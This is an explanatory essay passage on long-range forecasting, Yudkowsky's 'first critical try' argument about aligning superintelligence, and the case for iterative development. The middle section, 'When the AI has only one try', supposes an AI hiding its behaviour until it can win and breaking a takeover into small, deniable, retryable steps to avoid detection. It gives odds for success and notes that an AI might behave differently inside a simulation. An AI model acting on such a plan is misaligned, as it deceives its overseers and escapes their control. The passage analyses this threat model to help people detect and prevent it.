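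Forecasts of this length are useful to an agent that can revise its plans, as Millner and Heyen's work on adjustment suggests. They are less useful for a decision whose consequences will take 30 years to appear, and there is little evidence of how accurate forecasts are over such periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to score. One from 1975 predicted that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, without specifying whether a brief burst would count. Even when forecasts have been scored, the effect of the time horizon is hard to isolate because people ask different kinds of questions about next month and about the next decade. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* finds too many such complications to draw a confident conclusion.

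Some of the best evidence comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who in 1988 and 1997 asked specialists and generalists to estimate the chances of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years. They could score the last of the 25-year forecasts in 2022. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

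These results show that useful foresight over 25 years is possible on at least one subject. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. They also had few participants, who answered in a hurry, and the researchers do not think the study can settle the dispute. Nobody has yet had time to find out how well the latest AI systems forecast over decades. Testing them on past events is difficult because they may have learned the outcomes in training.

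### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that aligning a superintelligence, or making sure that it pursues goals that are safe for people, is a one-shot problem. He set out the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If a system is too weak to overpower humanity, its builders can survive its failures, study them and try again.
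2. If a system is strong enough to overpower humanity and has the wrong goals, its first failure may be the last.
3. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, which have more options and may behave well only until they can win.
4. The builders must therefore succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system at the dangerous level.

Yudkowsky writes that human scientists could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. As an example of how science normally progresses, he says researchers built neural networks for decades with a component called a sigmoid before they discovered that a simpler one worked better. He expects the first critical try at alignment to rely on methods as immature as the sigmoid.

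People who favour iterative development reply that researchers can learn a great deal from the attempts before the critical one. Weaker systems may show early forms of deception or power-seeking, which researchers can study and learn to prevent. Those systems can also help with the research. The transition may also be gradual, with many systems monitoring one another and no single moment when everything depends on one system. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, one of which is what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

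The disagreement is mostly about whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. A train's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so engineers can test the brakes at 20 metres per second and calculate that stopping from 50 will take about six times the distance. They also know what could spoil the calculation, such as overheated brakes. Nobody has a comparable law that relates how an AI behaves when it cannot escape human control to how it behaves when it can. Yudkowsky's argument is strong on this point but weaker as a prediction of failure, because researchers may find such a law, or enough warning signs to do without one.

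Iterative development also depends on warning signs appearing early enough for people to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability becomes detectable well before it becomes decisive, and doubles every 3.6 months, the rate reported for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. If people need a year to notice a problem, develop a remedy and apply it, the ability grows about tenfold in the meantime. If they need three months, it less than doubles. Task length may be a poor measure of the ability to escape control, but under any measure the remedy has to be in place before the ability becomes decisive.

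### When the AI has only one try

An AI that wanted to seize control would have a similar problem. If it tried openly and failed, people could shut it down, retrain it and watch its successors more closely. It could not practise against real armies, companies and governments, so it would have to predict how they would react to something they had never seen. The sceptics' argument about chaos is strongest here, because a single decisive attempt is close to an open-loop plan.

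The AI would be better off if it could split the attempt into small steps and abandon any of them without anyone noticing. It might earn money, gain access to computers or win people's trust, observe the result each time, and wait for a better opportunity if a step went badly. Each step could also have an innocent explanation.

Suppose an AI needs to complete ten steps to take over, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. If any failure exposes the AI, it has a 35 per cent chance of completing all ten. If it can retry a failed step until it succeeds or gets caught, its chances depend on how often people notice its failures. It completes all ten steps 58 per cent of the time if people notice half of its failures, and 90 per cent of the time if they notice one in ten.

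This lets people look for failed steps, investigate them, and require approval for actions that would be hard to reverse, even if they cannot predict the AI's plan. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may also have to act before it has a good chance of success. A clumsy early attempt would then give people the non-critical try that supporters of iteration hope for.

People may have to stop many attempts, however, while an AI needs only one to succeed. If 20 systems each make an independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. This assumes that people learn nothing from earlier failures.

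### Staging, pilots, simulations and safety margins

Engineers often succeed at one-shot tasks by testing as much as they can beforehand. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. When Apollo 11 attempted the first landing two months later, only the last part of the descent, the landing and the take-off were new. Testing in stages reduces how much of a task has to work the first time. It works less well when the danger appears only at full scale, as it might with an AI that behaves differently once it is strong enough to win against humans.

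A pilot project tries the whole task on a small scale, but it can miss rare or slow harms. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one person in 1,000, there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will have it. A one-year trial cannot reveal an effect that takes ten years to develop, however many people take part.

Simulations let people fail repeatedly with little harm, and they can compress years into minutes. A student who loses $2,000 in the beer game can learn to account for beer that has been ordered but not delivered before managing a real warehouse. But somebody has to check a simulation against reality, as forecasters can do every day with a weather model. Nobody can check a simulation of a superintelligence that way, and an AI that recognises a simulation may behave differently inside it.

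Safety margins offer some protection against dangers that nobody has listed. A bridge built to carry twice its expected load can survive many kinds of mistakes. Margins are much less effective against errors that grow exponentially, because doubling the margin adds only one doubling time. In the epidemic, doubling the number of hospital beds would give the government three more days. The government would gain seven days by preparing the lockdown in advance, so that it took effect in seven days instead of 14.
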